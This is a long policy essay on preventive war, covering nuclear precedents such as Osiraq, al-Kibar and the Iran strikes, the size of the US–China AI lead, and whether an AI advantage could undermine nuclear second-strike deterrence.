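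Israel's two raids were much easier. France had supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor, and international inspectors had access to it, so Israel knew exactly where the target was. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could not fight Israel as well. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, described the danger as another Holocaust. The Osiraq raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Syria built its reactor at al-Kibar in secret with North Korean help, and Israel destroyed it before it began operating. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be simple but the political "blowback" severe, and he declined. The two governments agreed on the target and on how easily aircraft could destroy it, but they differed in how much a Syrian bomb would threaten them and in what consequences they expected from preventing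 one.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a war can be fought over a nuclear programme that no longer exists, when the programme is hard to observe and the attacker expects to win easily. International inspectors reported in March that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their own search eventually concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Levy notes that American leaders relied heavily on popular fear of an Iraqi bomb to justify the war. It is hard to tell from their speeches how far they shared that fear.

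Iran was a harder target than any Israel had attacked before. Its nuclear facilities were spread across several sites, some underground, and it could threaten shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a risk Fuhrmann had pointed out years earlier. By the summer of 2025 it also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that bombs usually require. In an interview cited in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

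American intelligence judged that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a bomb. But Israel believed, according to Just Security's *Why War?*, that Iran meant to rush towards one because its network of allied armed groups was falling apart. The CIA's director argued that the lack of an order meant little when so much of the work was done. The network's collapse therefore made a future bomb seem more likely, and it also made an attack seem less risky because it weakened Iran's ability to retaliate.

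The motives for the war that began on 28 February 2026 are less clear, and it would be hard to justify assigning it just one. Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026) reports that American leaders variously described the strikes as a way to set back the nuclear programme and as a way to forestall an Iranian missile attack. The nuclear argument is preventive, while the missile argument would be pre-emptive if the government believed an attack was imminent. President Trump also said he wanted regime change.

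Across these cases, the size of the feared shift is a poor guide to whether a state attacked or held back. The expected damage from a war is a better guide. The United States held back where it foresaw a large war, and the attackers chose opponents that could not respond in kind. Iran only partly fits this pattern because its retaliation in 2026 was substantial. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, and by November the Pentagon put the American military cost at $48.3 billion.

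### What the attacks achieved

An attack is worth more if it stops a rival's gain than if it only delays it. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids caused modest delays. The wartime raids were less effective, often because aircraft missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused delays came well before the target country was close to having a bomb, which is when international law gives such attacks the least support.

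Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor may have made Iraq more determined. Fuhrmann and Kreps credit the raid with one lasting benefit, that France refused to help the programme afterwards. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability without a firm programme to build a bomb. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, so the raid did not clearly speed up the bomb. Still, Iraq was close to being able to build one ten years later, when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the programme. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have gone without the raid.

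Early official claims about how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Trump called the programme "obliterated", Israel's atomic energy commission claimed a setback of many years, and the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Later intelligence estimates of the setback were lower. According to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026), analysts thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year.

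Slattery, Landay and Banco, writing for Reuters in May 2026, found that this estimate had not changed after two more months of war, mostly against conventional military targets. On these figures, the 2025 strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need, and the opening months of the 2026 war added no measurable delay.

The estimates describe how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it started, and it may not have started. The Associated Press quoted Grossi in October as saying that his agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites (*Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). If Iran is still waiting, the strikes have already delayed a bomb by longer than the intelligence estimates alone suggest.

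But the strikes also made the programme much harder to monitor. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA after the June 2025 war, and a year later inspectors still could not account for its enriched uranium (Reuters, *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change*, 2026). Grossi thinks most of the highly enriched uranium is probably still at Isfahan (Arab News, *Iran's highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site*). Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when Western governments pressed Iran again (Murphy, 2026).

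The same problem affects a plant that the bombs may have missed. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know 17 months later exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. A government that wants to wait until a rival is close to a bomb before acting needs to know how close the rival is. The attackers gave up some of that knowledge in return for a delay, which made both a surprise bomb and a mistaken attack more likely.

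### The shifts that left little trace

All these counts suffer from a selection problem. Suppose 100 governments consider a nuclear programme that their rivals could detect and bomb. Eighty give up the idea because they expect an attack, 15 accept a negotiated limit, and five go ahead and are attacked. A study of only those five would suggest that nuclear programmes always lead to attacks, while a study of all 100 would put the rate at 5%. Neither rate shows that the threat of attack influenced all 100 decisions.

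Decisions about preventive war often leave few records. To reduce this problem, Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, examined states that considered building the bomb, including ones that never built it, and identified the rivals most likely to attack each one. They argue that weak states without a strong protector often lack the opportunity to build nuclear weapons, because a rival would attack before they finished.

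Cases where the parties negotiated are easier to identify. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, according to William Perry, then the defence secretary. The Agreed Framework settled that crisis only temporarily, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited enrichment until the United States withdrew in 2018. A dataset of attacks would leave out both periods of restraint, although the danger of war helps explain why the parties negotiated.

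The bias can also lead researchers to underestimate the danger of power shifts. A successful preventive war stops the rival's rise, so later figures show no shift, and researchers who use those figures will treat the war as having some other cause. So neither Lemke's weak result nor Allison's high rate settles how strongly an expected power shift pushes governments towards war.

### Power shifts between nuclear-armed states

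No nuclear-armed state has begun a war against another to stop it from becoming stronger. The Soviet Union considered doing so in 1969, during its border conflict with China, which had tested its first bomb five years earlier. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would respond to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried out such a strike. India and Pakistan have fought since both acquired the bomb, most recently in 2025, but over territory and terrorism.

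Two other shifts were larger but did not lead to preventive war. American cities were almost safe from Soviet nuclear weapons in 1949 and entirely exposed to them within two decades. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broke up, without attacking the rival that gained from its decline. Its arsenal still protected it from invasion, and a war would have done nothing for its failing economy. These cases fit the theory's prediction that states may tolerate even a large shift when war would be very destructive.

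This evidence about open war is encouraging, but it comes from only a handful of cases, and some of them were dangerous. In 1962 the United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. Partly to close the gap, Khrushchev secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and the resulting crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. A nuclear-armed state that is falling behind may avoid preventive war and still take risks that could lead to war.

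Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly than if it is trying to prevent one. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States let it end, but a preventive war at that time would have been slow, uncertain and ruinous for its allies. A state with a monopoly might choose differently if it expected a quick victory with little retaliation.

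The side falling behind would also be in a new position. In the major shifts since 1949, nuclear-armed states that lost ground could usually expect some of their weapons to survive an attack, which limited what a stronger rival could demand of them. The historical record is much less reassuring about a shift that would remove that protection.

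## Does AI give some states a lead, and how long does it last?

American companies make the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese ones trail them by roughly half a year. No other country is close to either. That lead could matter a great deal or hardly at all, because a better model adds to a state's power only once people use it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs. To express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, they find the date when an American model first did as well as the Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score that adjusts for their difficulty. On that score, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

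The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, using some tasks that it keeps secret. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another leading Chinese model, followed in July.

A week later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calculated the lag on two scales and got very different answers.

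| Source | Chinese model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis scores | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI's method | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 5 months |

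The low figure comes from an index by the company Artificial Analysis that gives heavy weight to short programming jobs and office-style tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong. Kimi K3 did much worse on a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an American model seven months older. Moonshot's published results included no tests of hacking.

Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages depend on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school-level competition problems, against 99.5% for the American model Claude Mythos Preview. On a secret test of rewriting programs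 in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%.

For publicly available models in late 2026, a reasonable estimate of China's lag behind the United States is five to nine months. American developers have released stronger models since July, while some Chinese releases have been delayed. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested a lag of up to nine months.

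All these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government worried about a power shift needs a forecast of how long it will take to match what the leader has now. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, by March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking figure. Projecting from the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave a lag of a little under nine months. Both estimates could be well off, because they extend short trends and rely on a conversion of Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview.

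### Who has the computing power?

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. By then, smugglers had probably brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausibly 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until recently.

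The United States has seven times as much compute, so a lead of only half a year is surprisingly short. One explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and how fast they run. Two countries with identical models would still be unequal if one could run ten million copies and the other only a million.

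### From a better model to a stronger state

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools across American industries and an education system that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of chip, but it did not overtake the United States, where more industries adopted computers.

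If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model will matter little compared with differences in adoption that build up over decades. It is not obvious which country those differences favour. In earlier work, Ding found that China was weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, but Chinese policy now aims directly at adoption. Chan (2026) says in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that policymakers in Beijing want to put AI to use and are not trying to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

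China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that American companies have more paying customers. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely models are used, because many Chinese models are cheap or free. Chinese developers release most of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use these models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. A country can therefore gain from models its rival invented, as the United States is doing even though it is ahead in invention.

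Military use can lag even further behind. Britain built the first aircraft carriers with a full-length flight deck, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were using carriers more effectively. Slow procurement could waste a lead in AI in the same way. Suppose American developers finish a model six months before their Chinese rivals, but the American armed forces take 24 months to put such a model into service and China's take 12. China would then field the capability six months before the United States.

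There is little public evidence on how the two armed forces compare. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in its *Red Lines* report (published in translation by the Chinese news site Huxiu, 2026) that leading Chinese models could already help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely. Outsiders struggle to check such claims because civilian and military AI systems are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

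Ding's argument has an important exception. A team with one very strong model and enough chips could find flaws in a rival's software or encryption without waiting for factories, schools or armies to change. Having the best model matters most directly in this kind of work, and the advantage could arrive too quickly for the rising state to offer compensation first.

### What could lengthen the lead

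If AI speeds up AI research, the country with the best models will improve them fastest. Its lead in capability can then grow even if its lead in months stays the same. scaling01 estimates that the length of programming tasks that models can complete with about 50% success, measured by how long a person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a country with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks nearly three times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

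The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mixed, even within one company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

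In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

A measured index is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview, but both could be right. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major source of the gains without making them come any faster, and a rival with weaker AI assistants could fall behind even while the leader's progress looked steady. Chinese developers also have capable assistants, so how far they fell behind would depend on how much research benefits from assistants that are half a year more advanced.

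Developers can also lengthen the lead, perhaps unintentionally, by withholding models, since a follower can't study or copy models it can't use. scaling01 suspects that American companies held back their strongest models in mid-2026 because they were unsure what the law would allow, and says their longer safety testing may hide another month of their lead.

Chip controls work more slowly. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as its Chinese competitor Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. Washington could undo much of this advantage by allowing more chip sales to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could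 produce domestically until at least 2028.

Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of such computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects a release to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. From Beijing's point of view, such a rule is a foreseeable loss of power, and an American official decides how large that loss will be.

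### What could shorten it

The quickest way to catch up would be to steal a finished model. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale and enough skilled people to improve it.

Distillation is a slower but much easier way to copy a model. A developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated versions of the technique. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

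Beren (2026) strongly disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He argues that a stronger model's answers are a helpful starting point for training a model to reason, but are far from the main reason for Chinese AI progress, and that cutting off access to them would not slow that progress much.

American companies have since made distillation harder, which provides a rough test. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of a very large model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model about a quarter of the size, and said it performed as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. So far the defences seem to have delayed Z.AI rather than stopped it, but a single anonymous account of one product can't settle the dispute.

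tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggling, distillation and espionage. The distinction matters for forecasting. If most of the capability is homegrown, China would keep advancing while American companies slowed down, and the lead would shrink. If most of it comes from American models, China would slow down too.

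Open-weight models spread the gains from AI beyond China. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. British government testers put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. As long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models, any government with enough chips can therefore stay within about half a year of the leaders without developing its own.

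The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability also keeps falling. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train and scores 126. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores 145. These efficiency gains help a follower reach the leader's earlier level with fewer chips. They don't necessarily help it overtake the leader, which can apply the same gains to a much larger stock of compute.

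### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic's employees had apparently been using a version of the model since 24 February. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

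Insiders were therefore about six weeks ahead of the chosen partners and 15 weeks ahead of the public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

By the summer, Chinese developers had not matched the best American models at exploiting software flaws. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 could still do some harm, since it completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in one of ten attempts.

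Other governments knew that the capability existed and who had it, and after June they could try a similar model themselves. Safeguards kept them from freely testing its hacking ability, but CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview with many of those safeguards switched off. A planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that China would have something similar within a year.

They could also see that, in this case, American companies had been at least six weeks ahead of what public models showed. Any later comparison of public models could therefore miss a hidden lead of unknown size. The announcement also did not make clear whether American intelligence agencies were using the model to attack anyone. Even purely defensive work could hurt a rival, because repairs to widely used software protect people everywhere but also close flaws that foreign spies may have been relying on.

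### The restricted cryptographic findings

Outsiders had much less information about a second case, from the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and had told the US government about them. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026).

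The companies replied on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A foreign government can infer from this that weaknesses exist and that the US government knows about them, but not which systems they affect. Nothing important has changed if they affect only outdated methods, but if they affect the encryption that its own embassies and armed forces use, the United States may soon be able to read their messages. Reassurance from the NSA would not count for much, because the agency breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

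Washington could settle the matter by describing the weaknesses, but that would help others exploit them and help its rivals repair their own systems. Japan faced the same dilemma before its war with Russia in 1904.

The length of this lead is also harder to judge. A weakness in a code stays useful until the people using the code replace it, which can take years, and replacing it does not protect messages already intercepted and stored. But rivals may find the same weakness themselves. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Chinese models are five to nine months behind, their developers might be able to make the same discoveries by the middle of 2027, and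 they have a good reason to look once they learn that there is something to find.

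## Could a lead in AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state with a secure second strike can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any attack, so it can fall far behind in wealth and technology without fearing conquest. If a lead in AI could remove this protection, the leader could win a war while suffering little harm itself, and its rivals would face the largest power shift since 1945. If it could not, then in the bargaining model, war between nuclear powers would remain so destructive that hardly any power shift would force one.

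*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance.

Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every rival. Against a nuclear-armed state, this would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even a state with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage because the technical conditions are so demanding.

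### How AI might disarm a nuclear state

An attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, by cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or by shooting down the missiles fired in return. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe these methods in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and doubt that AI will make any of them feasible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that it probably will make all three feasible in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

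Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest ones, along with the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. He also imagines mouse-sized drones slipping across borders to sabotage weapons.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in more detail how submarines and missile trucks could be tracked. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers might see a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites could track missile trucks on land.

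Aschenbrenner predicts that an attacker will be able to cripple much of a rival's armed forces by hacking its command networks. Pimpale is more cautious and thinks an attacker probably couldn't take over an early-warning system but might delay or confuse it. Even a short delay would matter, because missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

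Missile defence has usually been at a disadvantage because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the country leading in AI might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. The rival would then spend more on each new missile than the leader spent to stop it.

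Such savings seem difficult to achieve, judging by Pimpale's own figures. Two American rocket companies spend between half and two thirds of their money on research and office costs, and the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI made all the research and office work free, total costs would fall by half to two thirds, well short of the 99% the example requires. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because production costs include engineers' pay and components whose price mostly reflects testing. That is plausible, but a hundredfold saving would require almost everything to become cheaper, including materials and factory work.

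### How long a lead would it take?

Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on speed. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, or even a few months if AI improved itself fast enough.

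If military technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a country would need to be two to three years ahead to open a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The best public Chinese models trail American ones by about five to nine months, which at that pace would amount to four to eight years of military progress. To turn a six-month lead into a 20-year gap, progress would have to run at 40 times its normal speed. Even then, the leader would have 20 years' worth of designs but would still need to build the weapons.

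The size of the gap matters more than who reaches a milestone first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China would be unlikely to lose its great-power standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise doubt that a slight lead would bring a decisive advantage. A rival that is only slightly behind can use its own AI to look for countermeasures.

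### Fearon's reply

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another despite AI. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers that may already be in the air and weapons in deep storage, all at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt. The attacker could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions it could not check against a real strike.

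If a strike involves 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 37%. This model is crude because planners build in backups and some failures would not matter. Assuming independence can also make the defender look safer than it is, because a sensor that exposes one submarine may expose the whole fleet.

The attacker could also rehearse parts of the attack. A navy could test a new detector on its own submarines and then shadow a rival's for months without firing. But it could not rehearse destroying every target within minutes, or know beforehand how the other side's officers would react.

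The physical obstacles to finding submarines are severe. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and Winter-Levy puts the search area at tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to find one could ruin a first strike. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

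An attacker would probably try to combine sonar, radar, magnetic readings and intercepted messages into a single picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. Fearon relies on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that decoys can make it harder still. Geist's claim is stronger than Fearon's. But such results often concern the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker might need only a good approximation for one particular fleet.

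Deception helps the side that is hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible superweapon a "fog of war machine" that would use AI to generate elaborate deceptions. A defender could use the same machine to fill an attacker's screens with false submarines and missile trucks.

Fearon lists many other defenses. A state could air-gap its command systems, meaning keep them off outside networks, and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. Commanders could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict without seeing the coin. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Even a successful attack on those systems would probably disrupt them only temporarily, and the attacker would have to destroy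 the weapons before the other side restored control.

A near-perfect missile shield would encourage a rival to deliver its bombs some other way. The rival could smuggle small ones into the shielded country or leave them on the seabed. If missile submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake respectively. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

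Economic growth would not remove the problem either. If two economies start out equal, and AI makes one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be more than eight times as large after ten years. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate terms to Russia on matters that Moscow considers vital. North Korea is a more extreme case, with 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive.

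Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Fearon defends his position by arguing that no policy could protect against AI if it may have any power that physics allows. He accepts that reliable mind control over a rival's leaders would defeat deterrence. An unknown weapon that could do the same remains possible, and its owner might be able to test it in secret. But the further the weapon was from existing science, the less evidence a government would have to justify risking its cities on it. Fearon's case is the stronger one for methods that anyone can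 currently describe.

### When countermeasures arrive late

Fearon acknowledges that most of his countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI appreciably sped up science, a defender that took this long to change its weapons might not be able to stay ahead of an adversary's new ways of defeating them.

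The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because weapons have improved slowly. It imagines the United States fielding a complete force of long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack first. AI that automated military research could create a similar gap.

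The United States has held a temporary advantage of this kind before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The United States did not use the opportunity to attack, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

The attacker faces delays too. Pimpale's plan requires large constellations of satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival would see much of this deployment, and could disperse its missile trucks and put out decoys long before it could replace a submarine. A lead in software would be more dangerous. The leader could start using a new way of reading data from existing sensors, or exploiting a hidden flaw in a command system, within weeks, and its rival might not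 notice.

### A second strike that is only partly secure

AI does not have to abolish the second strike to change how governments behave. Suppose that a first strike disarms the other side with probability *q*. If it fails, retaliation causes a loss *L*, and the strike itself costs *i* in either case. Using this set-up, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a strike pays only if the gain from success exceeds

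(*i* + (1 − *q*) × *L*)/*q*.

If the strike itself causes the attacker no losses, a 50% chance of success makes it worthwhile only if the gain is at least as large as the loss from retaliation. At 80%, the gain need only be a quarter as large, and at 95%, about a nineteenth. The paper assumes that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, would leave the loser no second strike, which is the point in dispute.

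The formula assumes that the attacker would be safe if it did nothing. In a crisis, however, it may fear that the other side will strike first and cause the same loss *L*. It then does better to attack, even with nothing to gain, if it thinks being attacked is more likely than its own strike failing. If its strike has an 80% chance of success, it does better to attack when it puts the risk of being attacked above 20%. Fearon likewise thinks that a planned strike outside a crisis is unlikely and that mutual fear during a crisis is the more realistic danger.

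The effects of improvements in different methods also multiply. If a strike destroys 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 remain, and if missile defences stop 90% of those, three get through. Better tracking and better interceptors can therefore together remove most of a second strike, even if neither could do so alone.

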